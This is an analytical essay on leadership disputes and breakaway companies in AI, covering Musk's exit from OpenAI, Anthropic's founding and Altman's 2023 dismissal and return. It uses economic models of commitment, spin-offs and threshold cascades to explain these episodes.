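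The condition does not depend on V, because a bigger prize makes betrayal more tempting but also makes the allies' work more valuable, and the two effects cancel. In this simplest version of the model, a company building AGI is no more prone to the problem than any other company, unless its leader will later need his partners less.

The result changes if betrayal also carries a fixed penalty F, such as damages in court or a ruined reputation. The condition becomes s ≤ k + F/V. Take k as 10% and F as $5 billion:

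| Value of the prize | Largest share the leader can credibly promise |
|---|---|
| $10 billion | 60% |
| $100 billion | 15% |
| $1,000 billion | 10.5% |

So a penalty that would stop the owner of a mid-sized company from breaking a promise has little effect when the prize is enormous. AGI could make a leader's promises less credible by replacing the work of the people who received them and by making the prize very large compared with any penalty. The illustration leaves out conscience, which also deters some people from breaking promises, and it treats control as if partners could divide it like money.

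In Myerson's remedy, the leader organises his supporters into a court that could bring him down. The leader accepts this threat because it makes his promises believable and so wins him more support. The nearest equivalent at OpenAI would have been a board that could dismiss Musk, which his plan did not provide at the start.

Musk also had a commitment problem. In November 2017 he estimated that he had supplied about 70% of the cash, according to Brockman's notes. Once OpenAI had spent the money on staff and computers, his partners would need him less and could take what they had learned to a new company. He demanded that they promise to stay in order to make it harder for them to leave. Most investors in young companies face this risk, whatever the industry.

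### Whether expectations about AGI caused the break

The best evidence that AGI mattered is what Brockman and Sutskever wrote about their change of mind. They were ready to accept Musk's terms while they were thinking about their financial return over two or three years, but drew back when they considered what control would mean if the company succeeded. They would probably have signed if they had been offered the same equity in an equally valuable software company. Their answer to Musk about leaving also fits the illustration closely, since they were in effect predicting that k would fall, years before AI could do much of a researcher's work.

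The letter was part of a negotiation, and fear of an AGI dictatorship may partly have been a flattering reason for turning down a difficult boss. Musk had invited them to check his references, and one person warned that he tends to vilify people who quit his companies. By November, Brockman's journal was largely about fundraising, Tesla and wanting to get back to work. But the letter was a risky choice if they only wanted a polite excuse. They knew they might lose both Musk and Altman, and Musk was OpenAI's main source of money. They also admitted to unflattering motives.

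Musk's side of the dispute looks more ordinary. Founders and investors in all kinds of companies want a majority stake and the top job, and he explained his demand partly by bad experiences elsewhere. His departure in February 2018 fits the AGI explanation even less well. Someone who feared what his partners might do with AGI would have had reason to keep his seat as long as he thought they could build it, but Musk thought they would fail. He also gave up little by leaving, because he had no shares in the non-profit and could work on AI at Tesla.

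Expectations about AGI probably explain why the others refused Musk control in September, while disagreement over money and strategy better explains why he left five months later. Founders of any valuable company might have fought over shares and titles, but they would have been less likely to risk losing their main backer over what he might do with the company years later.

The other three stayed together despite the fear of one-person control. Brockman and Sutskever had asked Altman hard questions about his motives, but they kept working with him after he became chief executive in 2019. One difference from Musk's plan is that Altman answered to a non-profit board with the legal power to dismiss him, roughly the kind of check Myerson had in mind.

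## How a dissenting group leaves to found a rival

Less than three years after Musk's exit, OpenAI split again. Dario Amodei, its vice-president of research, resigned in December 2020, and he and a group of colleagues founded Anthropic the following month. Musk had left alone, but Amodei's group included many of the people behind OpenAI's best model, so they could continue their work elsewhere.

### Exit and voice

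The economist Albert Hirschman gave the standard account of this choice in his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. People who are unhappy with an organisation can leave it, which he called exit, or try to change it from inside by complaining, arguing or voting, which he called voice. Loyalty makes them slower to leave and so gives voice more time to work. A believable threat to leave can also make voice more effective, because leaders listen to people they need to keep. But people who can leave easily have less reason to argue, and those who care most about quality often go first, so the organisation loses its most determined critics.

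Leaving is harder when the work needs a team. Suppose five researchers would each rather be at a new company, but only if the other four come too. Whoever resigns first risks being the only one to leave, so all five may stay for years. A manager they all trust can solve this by asking all five at once. That may be one reason the founders of breakaway companies have often been senior managers or scientists at the company they left.

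### A model of leaving over a disagreement

Klepper and Thompson (2009), in *Disagreements and Intra-industry Spinoffs*, worked out mathematically when a dissenter should go. By a spin-off they mean a firm founded by people who worked for another firm in the same industry. In their model, a firm's managers choose a strategy x without knowing the best strategy, θ. The firm is worth

A − (θ − x)²,

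so it loses value the further its strategy is from the best one. The managers begin with similar views. Each then receives private evidence about θ and reports it honestly to the others. If they all knew how reliable one another's evidence was, they would end up agreeing. Klepper and Thompson assume instead that one manager has better evidence than his colleagues realise. He gives it more weight than they do, and his view drifts away from theirs. The firm adopts a weighted average of what its managers want, and he leaves as soon as

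Δ² ≥ k,

where Δ is the gap between the strategy he would choose and the one the firm has chosen, and k is the cost of starting a new firm.

Whether a dissenter leaves depends on his influence as well as how strongly he disagrees. Suppose he wants a strategy 10 units away from the one all his colleagues want, and starting a firm costs 50. If his view counts for half, the firm settles midway, so Δ is 5. He stays, because Δ² is 25, which is less than 50. If a new chief executive cuts his weight to a fifth and nobody's opinion changes, Δ rises to 8 and he leaves, because Δ² is now 64.

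Klepper and Thompson's model reproduces several patterns from older industries. Spin-offs are rare when a firm is new, because its managers haven't learned enough to disagree, and become rarer once the evidence has settled the question. In cars, lasers, semiconductors and law firms, the spin-off rate rose until the parent was about 14 years old. Spin-offs are also more common around a takeover or a change of chief executive. Better firms produce more of them, and spin-offs do better than most other new firms. Klepper and Thompson explain this success by assuming that the dissenter really knows more than his colleagues, and they admit that this practically assumes the result.

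They also collected case histories. Ransom Olds fell out with Samuel Smith, who had financed his car company, over whether to make larger cars and how to reduce defects. Olds lost the argument, was forced out in 1904, and then founded Reo with money from some of the other shareholders. At Fairchild Semiconductor in California, the head of research, Gordon Moore, did not see the full potential of integrated circuits, and in 1961 two groups left to make them elsewhere. Seven years later, Moore was frustrated himself, and he and Robert Noyce left to found Intel.

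Eight of the nine leading car spin-offs in the study grew out of a dispute at the parent firm. However, these were the industry's prominent successes, and much of the evidence comes from their founders, who may have preferred to remember arguing about engineering rather than pay. Charles Sporck, for example, left Fairchild for National Semiconductor partly because his stock options were meagre.

### Why Anthropic's founders left OpenAI

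Dario Amodei had co-led the team that built GPT-2 and GPT-3, the language models that persuaded much of the field that bigger models would keep getting better. Tom Brown, Ben Mann, Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish had worked on GPT-3 with him. Kaplan and McCandlish had also measured how performance improves with a model's size and computing power. Christopher Olah studied the inner workings of neural networks, Jack Clark ran policy, and Daniela Amodei was vice-president of safety and policy.

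Neither side described a quarrel at the time. OpenAI announced on 29 December 2020 that Amodei and a handful of colleagues were planning a project that would probably involve more research and less product development, and that it supported them. Amodei later told Fortune (2023) that a group within OpenAI believed models would keep improving with more computing power but that scale alone would not make them safe. He said the group trusted one another and left to work on that basis.

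His later accounts are much harsher. The Decoder reports that he said he left because he no longer trusted the sincerity of OpenAI's leaders, not because of technical disagreements. He had led the GPT-3 project, but people above him made the key decisions about governance, safety studies and how to release models. According to NDTV, he was not convinced that OpenAI was serious about "doing AI the right way", although it talked about this a lot. In a Bloomberg interview in June 2026, he said that disagreements over safety were not enough reason to leave, since people at Anthropic disagreed with him too, but that it was hard to stay when he felt the people in charge were dishonest. Business Today (2026) quotes him as concluding, "why argue with someone when you don't have the same vision".

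Dario Amodei said on Lex Fridman's podcast in 2024 that the dispute was about how to commercialise OpenAI's technology. He denied the popular explanation that he left because he objected to selling the technology at all, or to the company's deal with Microsoft, which invested $1 billion in 2019. He pointed out that he had helped commercialise GPT-3.

Sutskever gave a less flattering account of Amodei on 1 October 2025, in a deposition for Musk's lawsuit. One of OpenAI's lawyers asked him about a 52-page memo he had written for the board's independent directors in 2023. In it he had complained that Altman took no firm position when Amodei wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired. Sutskever said Altman should have accepted or rejected these conditions. He said he didn't know them precisely, but his overall sense was that they "were not fair" and that Altman should have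 rejected them outright.

Sutskever was not a neutral witness. He and Amodei had led research together, so Amodei would have gained authority at his expense. He also still owned part of OpenAI and thought it was probably paying his lawyers. But he had written the memo two years earlier to get Altman dismissed, and had little reason then to protect OpenAI's version of the split. He took much of the memo from Murati without checking it, though he probably saw this dispute firsthand.

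The two accounts are easier to reconcile than they look because, under the spin-off model, both describe someone who thought his judgment was better than his colleagues' and had too little influence over what the company did. Running all of research would have given him more influence. Someone who wanted power for its own sake might have made the same demand as someone who wanted safer AI, so we can infer little about his motives from the demand. Whether it was reasonable depends on the exact conditions, which Sutskever couldn't supply.

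Sutskever and Amodei made similar accusations against Altman. Sutskever's memo began by accusing him of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against each other. Sutskever also testified that Altman had told him and another research leader, Jakub Pachocki, conflicting things about how the company would be run. If Altman had similarly let both Amodei and Brockman think he was on their side, Amodei could have had good reason to distrust him, even if Amodei's own conditions were excessive. This is a guess, and both accusers now run rivals to Altman's company.

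Klepper and Thompson's model leaves out distrust, since the managers in it always report their views honestly. Someone who thinks a colleague is lying has reason to ignore what that colleague says, so talking no longer brings their views together. A dispute about how carefully to release an AI model can then go on indefinitely, though colleagues who believed each other might have settled it in a few meetings.

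An episode from November 2023 suggests that something other than research differences kept OpenAI and Anthropic apart. In the days after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, its directors and Anthropic's leaders briefly discussed a merger in which Anthropic would take over the leadership of OpenAI. Sutskever, who was on the call with both Amodeis, recalled that Anthropic was excited by the idea but raised practical obstacles. He did not know which side had proposed it. Dario Amodei was apparently willing to consider going back once Altman was gone, which could reflect a personal objection to Altman, an ambition to run OpenAI, or both.

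The break was probably mainly about trust and secondarily about authority, and both mattered most on questions of safety. The evidence is weaker than for the 2017 dispute because far fewer documents from 2020 are public. Amodei's account also became more personal as Anthropic grew into OpenAI's main competitor. He may have held back out of politeness in the early years, or the rivalry may have influenced his memory.

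### Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab

Sutskever testified in a deposition that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year before November 2023. He resigned six months after the attempt failed, and started Safe Superintelligence in June 2024. Asked why he had left, he said he had "a big new vision" that seemed more suitable for a new company, whose purpose was "a new and different kind of research". He did not mention Altman. At its launch, the company announced that safe superintelligence would be its only product and that this would spare it short-term commercial pressure.

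By his own account, he broke with OpenAI over research direction. But he had tried to remove the chief executive, and couldn't easily ask the same man to fund an expensive new line of research. The loss of trust probably made it impossible to pursue the idea inside OpenAI, whatever its scientific merits.

Murati's case is less clear. Sutskever testified that most or all of the screenshots in his memo came from her, including images of private messages between Altman and Brockman, so she evidently had serious complaints about Altman in 2023. Yet she stayed for ten months after his return. When she resigned in September 2024, she said she wanted time for her own exploration. Thinking Machines Lab, which she launched the following February, promised AI systems that people could understand better and adapt to their own needs. This is a difference over research and products rather than OpenAI's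 mission. Her distrust of Altman may have made leaving easier, but there is little evidence that it caused her to leave.

Neither Safe Superintelligence nor Thinking Machines Lab began as Anthropic did, with a whole group leaving OpenAI over the same dispute. Daniel Gross, one of Safe Superintelligence's three founders, was an investor who had never worked at OpenAI. John Schulman left OpenAI for Anthropic in August 2024, a month before Mira Murati resigned, and only later became a founder of her company, Thinking Machines Lab.

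### Leaving Google on good terms

Google has lost researchers in much the way Klepper and Thompson describe. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas left in 2021 and founded Character.AI after Google declined to release a chatbot they had built. Like the engineers who left Fairchild over integrated circuits, they believed in a product their employer was reluctant to sell.

The founders of Discovery Loop left without any known quarrel. Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind shakeup*, reported in August that Jeff Dean, Oriol Vinyals, Quoc Le and Sanjay Ghemawat were leaving Google to start the company. Dean had been at Google for almost 27 years, and he and Vinyals co-led Gemini, Google's main family of models. The news came the same day as the announcement that Hassabis was handing over Google DeepMind. Spin-offs in older industries also clustered around changes in leadership. But the four must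 have made their plans before that day, and the timing does not show whether they objected to the new arrangement.

Hours after Dean left Google, someone at a Stanford event asked him what he could do outside the company that he couldn't do inside. According to 刘 (2026), in *只失业了一秒钟*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, he answered that everyone in a small company can concentrate on one goal, and that a small team with enough money can now rent computing power on a scale that once only companies like Google could afford. He did not criticise Google. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had reportedly met the group several times to try to persuade them to stay. Google then invested in their new company and agreed to supply it with computing power.

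If there was no disagreement, this was not a split, but the case is still useful because Dean was in effect describing a fall in k, the cost of starting a firm. In *Our Seed Round*, Dean (2026) announced in December that Discovery Loop had raised $1.2 billion from investors including Alphabet, Google's parent company. When founding a company is this easy, a mild preference for a different approach can be enough to make someone leave. Recent departures may therefore be weaker evidence about how badly people disagreed than the Anthropic split is. They support the view that leaving became easier, rather than that controlling AI splits groups.

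### Whether shared beliefs hold a breakaway company together

A breakaway company might hold together better than its parent, because the people who join it have all rejected the same leaders or strategy, and those who disagreed with them have stayed behind. Anthropic is the obvious example, since its founders are all still there. NDTV quotes Amodei advising people with a strong idea to leave with those who agree, and then answer only for their own mistakes.

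Semiconductor history counts against the theory. Eight of the top people at William Shockley's laboratory left to found Fairchild in 1957 after disagreeing with him over technology and management. Fairchild then produced 24 spin-offs, more than any other firm in Silicon Valley's semiconductor industry. National Semiconductor and Intel, both founded by people who had left Fairchild, came next with nine and six. Agreement among Fairchild's founders did not prevent these later breaks, although the totals don't prove that its staff were unusually quarrelsome, since successful firms have more people who could leave.

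The spin-off model suggests why. In the model, managers agree when the firm begins, and the risk of a spin-off starts at zero and rises as they learn different things. Founders choose one another for their views on the question that divided the old company, but those views may not predict whether they will agree on the next question. Two people who agreed in 2020 that OpenAI took safety too lightly could easily disagree in 2026 about whether to sell a model to an army.

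Thinking Machines Lab and Safe Superintelligence also offer little support for the theory, since both soon lost founders. The theory's defenders could reply that these founders were never sorted by belief, since some had left OpenAI at different times and for different reasons, and others had never worked there. That may be right, but it leaves Anthropic as the only real test, and Anthropic's commercial success could also explain why its founders stayed.

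The sacrifices people made to join may matter more than their professed beliefs. Anthropic's first announced funding round, in May 2021, raised $124 million. Thinking Machines Lab's first round was about sixteen times as large, so joining it was an attractive financial bet even for someone indifferent to its aims. Discovery Loop wants to hire people who "believe deeply in our mission", and its founders held more than 400 interviews to find them. Interviews are a poor test of belief when the job is this desirable, because applicants who don't share the mission have a strong incentive to say they do.

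Sorting also affects the company that people leave. After Anthropic's founders left, OpenAI had fewer leaders who shared their worries, but conflict continued, and the board dismissed Altman three years later. OpenAI also had a new competitor that later dissenters, such as Leike, could join without having to build a company themselves.

### Whether a shared mission makes people more likely to leave

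An employee devoted to making AI safe, rather than to a particular company, can leave without giving up that purpose. OpenAI allowed for this in its 2018 charter, promising to stop competing with and start helping any other project that shares its values, takes safety seriously and comes close to building AGI first. By that standard, an employee who thinks a new company would serve that purpose better has a duty to consider leaving.

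A simple calculation shows when the mission should tip the decision. Let M be the value a person places on the mission succeeding, expressed in money. Let q₀ be the chance of success if she stays, q₁ the chance if she leaves, and L what she would personally lose in pay and position. She leaves if

M(q₁ − q₀) > L.

Suppose leaving would cost a member $20 million, and she thinks it would raise the mission's chance of success by one percentage point. If she values success at $1 billion, the gain is worth $10 million to her, and she stays. If she values it at $5 billion, the gain is worth $50 million, and she leaves. But if she thinks a new competitor would start a dangerous race and lower the chance of success, caring more about the mission makes her more determined to stay. Commitment to a mission strengthens whichever choice members already think serves it, so it can hold a group together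 while they trust the leaders and make a split more likely once they don't.

People also tend to believe what suits them. A researcher who wants to run a company has a motive to overestimate q₁, while one whose shares are about to become valuable has a motive to overestimate q₀, and both can cite the mission to justify themselves.

Hirschman would probably have expected the public mission of building safe AI to favour voice (protest) over exit. In an essay first published in 1974, Hirschman (1980) argued that he had been wrong to treat protest simply as a burden. When the public interest is at stake, people often find taking part rewarding, and striving for the goal is the next best thing to reaching it. Customers stop buying a food if they dislike its taste, but they complain if it is a health hazard. American universities that objected to corporate pollution or racial discrimination generally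 kept their shares and tried to change the companies' policies. Hirschman also expected voice to matter more when nobody yet knows how to supply what people want, as is the case with safe AI.

The universities in Hirschman's General Motors example could not have founded a rival carmaker, and selling their shares would have given up their influence without changing the company's behaviour. Anthropic's founders, by contrast, could leave OpenAI and keep working on the same problem, perhaps with more influence over it than before. An unsafe OpenAI model could still harm them, but they could hope to affect the company's behaviour by competing with it.

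Thompson and Chen (2011) point out in *Disagreements, employee spinoffs and the choice of technology* that many spin-offs form to continue with old ideas that the parent is abandoning. Their subject is technology, but the logic extends to purposes and suggests another reason why people with a mission might leave. When a company drifts from its original aim, the members most attached to that aim can stay faithful to it by leaving. Amodei's complaint about OpenAI's sincerity and Sutskever's plan for a company without commercial products both fit this pattern to some degree.

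A group can break away without a mission. The engineers who left Olds and Fairchild wanted to build better cars and chips, and they didn't need to believe that the fate of humanity depended on their work.

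## How OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman and why he returned

Musk and the Amodeis left OpenAI after losing arguments over who should run it. In November 2023, the directors who distrusted the chief executive, Sam Altman, had enough votes to dismiss him, so they did that rather than leave. They had a clear legal right to dismiss him, but Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted against him lost their seats.

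Most of those involved have since testified in Musk's lawsuit, in depositions or at the 2026 trial, about events from two years earlier. By then, Sutskever and Murati ran competitors, and Altman was defending his job. Text messages and documents from the week itself are more reliable than anyone's memory of it.

### How the majority formed

OpenAI's board had nine members at the start of 2023, but Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd left during the year. That left Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and three independent directors, who held no shares in the company: Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, who worked on AI policy at Georgetown University. OpenAI's bylaws let a majority of directors remove another director by written consent, without a meeting or any warning.

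| Directors on the board | Votes needed | Could four opponents dismiss Altman? |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 5 | No |
| 8 | 5 | No |
| 7 | 4 | Yes |
| 6 | 4 | Yes |

Sutskever had thought about removing Altman for at least a year, but he testified that "planning" was the wrong word because removal had not seemed feasible. He was waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". The board reached that point by chance, as directors left for different reasons.

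The table depends on the assumption that the directors who left would have sided with Altman, and two of them probably would have. Hoffman, who had invested in OpenAI, called around during the crisis to find out whether Altman had committed an offence and found nothing. Altman later thanked Hurd for his help that week. If only those two had stayed and backed him, the vote would have been tied four to four, and he would have kept his job.

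Removing Altman took four of the board's six votes, so any one of the four directors who opposed him could have saved him by voting no. Their majority might also not have lasted. *Inside OpenAI's crisis over the future of artificial intelligence*, a New York Times account reprinted in the Star-Advertiser, reports that directors had been clashing with Altman over who should fill the three empty seats. Two new directors friendly to him would have enlarged the board to eight and left his opponents one vote short of a majority.

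A dispute about Toner made the board's numbers more important. In October 2023 she published a paper that praised Anthropic for delaying a product release and criticised the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT had seemed to provoke elsewhere. Altman complained to her and then told his executives that he had reprimanded her. Sutskever thought the paper was close to "obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director and at one point supported asking her to leave the board. According to people who knew of the conversations, Altman also told other directors that McCauley wanted Toner off the board. McCauley told them this was "absolutely false", and an OpenAI spokesperson said that Altman remembered the conversations very differently.

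Removing Toner would also have taken four votes. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever had three between them, so they would have needed McCauley's. If Altman did misreport her view, he misreported the view of the director whose vote would have decided the matter. Some directors concluded that he was playing them against each other, and the episode probably did more to unite the four who removed him than any disagreement about AI.

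### The memo and the cost of secrecy

The independent directors had already discussed Altman with Sutskever when one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked Sutskever for supporting screenshots. Sutskever responded with his 52-page memo, which he sent as a disappearing email. He also wrote a second memo about Brockman. He kept both from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions "disappear".

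The material from Murati included a claim that Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. She had heard this from Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive, and Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it. The memo also accused Altman of lying to Murati about whether the company's top lawyer thought a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, had to go before an internal safety board. Sutskever admitted in his deposition that he hadn't known whether the model went through that board or whether Altman wanted it to. He had suggested that the directors speak to several colleagues, but couldn't recall any discussion of doing so. He now thinks second-hand knowledge is "an invitation for further investigation".

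None of this shows that the accusations were false. Murati stands by what she shared, and she repeated the central complaint under oath. But the directors had less independent evidence than they seemed to have. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) reports Toner's testimony that Murati's and Sutskever's concerns had materially advanced the board's own. If much of what Sutskever reported came from Murati, their accounts were closer to one source than two. The directors also had their own experiences to go on. Toner testified that she learned of ChatGPT's release only after an employee asked another director whether the board knew about it.

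The directors kept their plan secret because they feared that Altman would rally his network against them if he found out, and what he did over the following weekend suggests they were right. But secrecy also kept them from interviewing the people named in the memo, asking Altman for his side, or finding out how staff and investors would react. Sutskever had expected employees not to "feel strongly either way". He later called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. Altman could still rally his network after the vote, when the directors had to argue their case with almost nothing prepared.

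### From the dismissal to the deal

The four directors voted during a 15-minute video call on Thursday 16 November and signed a document that dismissed Altman and made Murati interim chief executive. They told him at about noon the next day, when he joined a call from a hotel in Las Vegas expecting to speak to Sutskever alone. He asked how he could help and promised to support Murati, but changed his mind within hours.

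OpenAI (2023) said publicly that it removed Altman because he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". Brockman lost his board seat too, although the directors expected him to stay in his job and report to Murati. He quit that day, and three senior researchers followed him. Microsoft, which had committed $13 billion to OpenAI, learned of the decision minutes before the public did. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, phoned D'Angelo to ask whether Altman had done anything nefarious, and D'Angelo said no.

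The directors then told about 15 OpenAI executives on a call that Altman had lied to the board, but that they could not elaborate for legal reasons. One employee shouted that it was a coup. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the directors that letting the company die could not be their duty. Toner replied that the company's destruction could be consistent with the board's mission. The executives demanded that the board resign that night and said they would all leave if it did not.

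Before 8 a.m. on Saturday, the directors D'Angelo and McCauley phoned Altman and asked him to help stabilise the company. More than two dozen supporters gathered at his house that day to lobby for his return. Murati joined them and told the board that she could no longer serve as interim chief. Nadella suggested that Altman could come to Microsoft, which gave Altman somewhere to take the staff if talks over his return failed.

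On a board call that weekend, probably on Saturday, Toner told the other directors about the proposal to merge with Anthropic, according to Sutskever. Sutskever was "very unhappy" with the idea. He recalled that the other directors were much more supportive, Toner most of all, and that none of them opposed it. At the trial he confirmed that the talks had taken place, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). In his deposition he could not say which practical obstacles had ended them.

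A merger would have given the directors a team of experienced leaders who did not answer to Altman, which they badly needed. But OpenAI's staff would have had to work for people who had left the company three years earlier after falling out with Altman, and they would probably have disliked this even more than his dismissal. The only detailed account of the talks comes from Sutskever, the director who liked the idea least.

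On Sunday Altman's side gave the board until 10 a.m. to resign. The directors were now willing to take him back if the two sides could agree on new directors. The two sides failed to agree on who the new directors would be, whether Altman should rejoin the board, and whether a law firm should review his conduct. That evening the board appointed Emmett Shear, a founder of the video-streaming company Twitch, as the second interim chief executive in three days. About a dozen employees came to his first staff meeting. Just before midnight Nadella announced that he was hiring Altman and Brockman to run a new laboratory at Microsoft, and he invited their colleagues to join them.

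The employees' letter came out on Monday. The South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits* reported that they demanded that the whole board resign and reinstate Altman and Brockman, and wrote that they might otherwise leave for Microsoft, which had assured them of jobs for everyone. Murati signed first. Sutskever also signed, and wrote publicly that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions. Investors were looking into legal action. *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In* reported that Shear, the board's own appointee, threatened to resign unless the directors showed him evidence of wrongdoing.

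D'Angelo and Altman broke the deadlock on Tuesday. D'Angelo proposed Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, as a director, and Altman liked the idea. Altman gave up his demand for a board seat and accepted an outside investigation. They reached a deal late that night in California, when it was already 22 November on the east coast. Altman would return as chief executive. D'Angelo would stay on the board with Summers and Bret Taylor, a former chairman of Twitter, while Toner, McCauley and Sutskever would leave. Altman and Taylor added in *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board* that Microsoft would get a non-voting observer. Altman told staff that the company had not lost any employees.

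### How a letter gets 747 signatures

Reported signature counts vary because employees were still signing. InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter* gives an early count, and Maginative's *OpenAI Employees Revolt, Demanding Board Resignation and Altman Reinstatement* gives a later one of 737. By the end of Monday, 747 of 770 employees had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Another widely quoted count is 745, and either figure is about 97% of the company.

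The 97% of employees who backed Altman's return may not all have strongly wanted him back. In the *threshold model* that the sociologist Mark Granovetter published in 1978, each person joins a collective act once a certain number of others have joined, and that number is the person's threshold. He imagined a crowd of 100 people with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 starts a riot alone, the person with threshold 1 joins, and the riot grows until it includes all 100. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would still riot, but nobody would join. Because two almost identical crowds can behave so differently, the number of people who join a collective act is an unreliable measure of how strongly each of them supports it.

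The same reasoning works for a letter. Let F(n) be the number of employees whose threshold is n or lower. When n people have signed, the total rises to F(n), and it stops rising when

F(n) = n.

The thresholds of OpenAI's staff are unknown, but invented ones show how the letter could have grown:

| Employees | Sign once this many others have | Total signatures |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 150 | 50 | 200 |
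| 300 | 200 | 500 |
| 247 | 500 | 747 |
| 23 | never | 747 |

In this example, only 50 people would have signed regardless of what their colleagues did. Suppose 60 of the 150 employees in the second row were a little more cautious and waited for 150 signatures instead of 50. The letter would get its first 50 signatures and then 90 more, but it would stop at 140 because nobody left would be willing to sign. If a job offer then made those 60 willing to sign after 100 signatures, the letter would reach 747 again.

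Murati's signature mattered because she was the board's own choice to lead the company, and staff who saw her name at the top had less reason to fear signing. Toner testified that Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow, but "didn't realize that she was the wind". If Murati had told her teams on Friday that she shared the board's concerns, many more people might have waited.

The rising counts don't prove a cascade, because signatures would also have climbed through the day if everyone had wanted Altman back from the beginning and opened the letter at different times. But there is some evidence of social pressure. Colleagues reportedly called and messaged people who hesitated, imploring them to sign.

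### Why people signed

Employees were loyal to Altman, and some showed it before the letter. On the Friday, before Microsoft had offered anyone a job, executives threatened to leave, and on the Saturday dozens of employees publicly answered Altman's posts with hearts. But the letter was mostly about the board. Its signatories complained about how the directors had dismissed Altman and called them "incapable of overseeing OpenAI".

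Employees with shares to sell also had a good financial reason to sign the letter calling for Altman's return, whatever they thought of his honesty. OpenAI was about to let them sell in a deal that valued the company at $86 billion, which meant millions of dollars for many of them. Thrive Capital, the lead investor, put the deal on hold within hours of the dismissal and reportedly suggested that it would go ahead only if Altman returned.

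The same employee had much less reason to carry out the threat, because she might have lost the sale by moving to Microsoft. Signing didn't commit anyone to leaving, either. The signatories wrote only that they "may choose to resign", according to InformationWeek, which quotes the letter. The Irish Times reports that the directors were ready to test how many would resign. Probably far fewer than 747 would have left, though losing even a few dozen of the best researchers could have crippled the company.

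Microsoft's offer made the threat believable because it let the staff leave together. Microsoft had the computing power to employ all of them at once, under the leaders they already had. Marc Benioff of the software company Salesforce also offered that day to match the salaries of OpenAI's researchers, and Suleyman invited them to Inflection, but the staff could not have rebuilt OpenAI if they had scattered across several employers.

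Fear may also have led some employees to sign. Toner said in 2024 that many had feared retaliation if they didn't support Altman. As the count rose, employees who were privately unsure had more reason to sign, because the board could hardly punish almost the whole company, while Altman looked more likely to return and only a few names would be missing. However, Toner had her own decision to defend, and employees who signed out of fear are unlikely to admit it in public.

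Some people signed because they thought the alternative was worse. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on one of OpenAI's long-term safety teams, told the jury she did not want everyone to end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care less about safety. She thought Altman's return was the best way to keep OpenAI from disintegrating, Sarkari Forms reports. Her signature seemed to support Altman, but she signed out of a worry that the directors might have shared.

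By saying so little, the board also made it easier for employees to agree with one another, because those who might have been troubled by a specific accusation never heard one. The directors were following legal advice, and may have wanted to protect Murati and others who had confided in them. But they were asking 770 people to risk their jobs and savings for a reason they would not explain, while Altman's supporters could speak freely.

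### Why Sutskever and Murati changed sides

Two of the people most responsible for the case against Altman helped bring him back. Sutskever testified that he signed to keep the company from being destroyed. Murati gave the same reason at a Bloomberg conference in June 2026, saying OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if she had not acted quickly, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026).

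Their stories are believable if each of them preferred OpenAI without Altman to OpenAI with him, and either to no OpenAI. They could then work with Toner and McCauley while the company seemed able to survive without Altman, and prefer his return to its collapse once it didn't. Toner seems to have been more willing to accept a collapse. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which destroying the company would serve its mission, but he testified that his answer at that point was "definitely 'No'". Altman's opponents had agreed on removing him but apparently not on what to do if that endangered the company.

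Toner was harsher about Murati, testifying that she had been "strikingly unsupportive" after the dismissal and seemed uninterested in telling her team that her own complaints had helped cause it. According to Field, Murati and Altman exchanged 78 text messages over 14 hours from Sunday evening. She told him things were going very badly and that she hoped Nadella could "help undo this". Murati may have wanted the board to restrain Altman without removing him. She may also have worried about herself. Someone who knew of the conversation later said Altman told Murati that his allies were looking for damaging information about people who had moved against him, though Altman doesn't recall this.

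Sutskever also had a great deal of money at stake. TechYes (2026) puts his vested shares at $4 billion when the board dismissed Altman, which seems too high. In May 2026 he told the court that his stake was worth about $7 billion, which was about 0.8% of OpenAI's $852 billion value. The same share would have been worth about $700 million in 2023, when OpenAI was valued at $86 billion, though he could have owned more then if he later sold shares or new investors diluted them. He testified that he had not been concerned about losing the money. Colleagues had also pressed him all weekend, and Brockman's wife had approached him in tears at the office, so we can explain why he gave way without assuming that money influenced him.

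### The witnesses and the outside review

Toner testified that there was "no one single cause" for Altman's removal. Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial* quotes her list, which covers his honesty and candour, his resistance to oversight, his manipulation of board processes, and two senior managers' complaints about how he ran the company. Piedmont Exedra reports that McCauley described a "toxic culture" in which others copied Altman's dishonesty. She also doubted that the non-profit board was really overseeing the business, and she expected the stakes for AI safety to rise.

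Murati's testimony was narrower. According to the Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026), she accused Altman of "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another" but called her concerns "completely management related". A list of complaints she gave him in September 2022 supports that description. In it, she described constant panic and changing priorities, and asked him to bring his worries to her instead of letting her hear them from others. She wrote the list more than a year before the dismissal, when she had no lawsuit or rival company to think about, so it is some of the best evidence of what bothered her.

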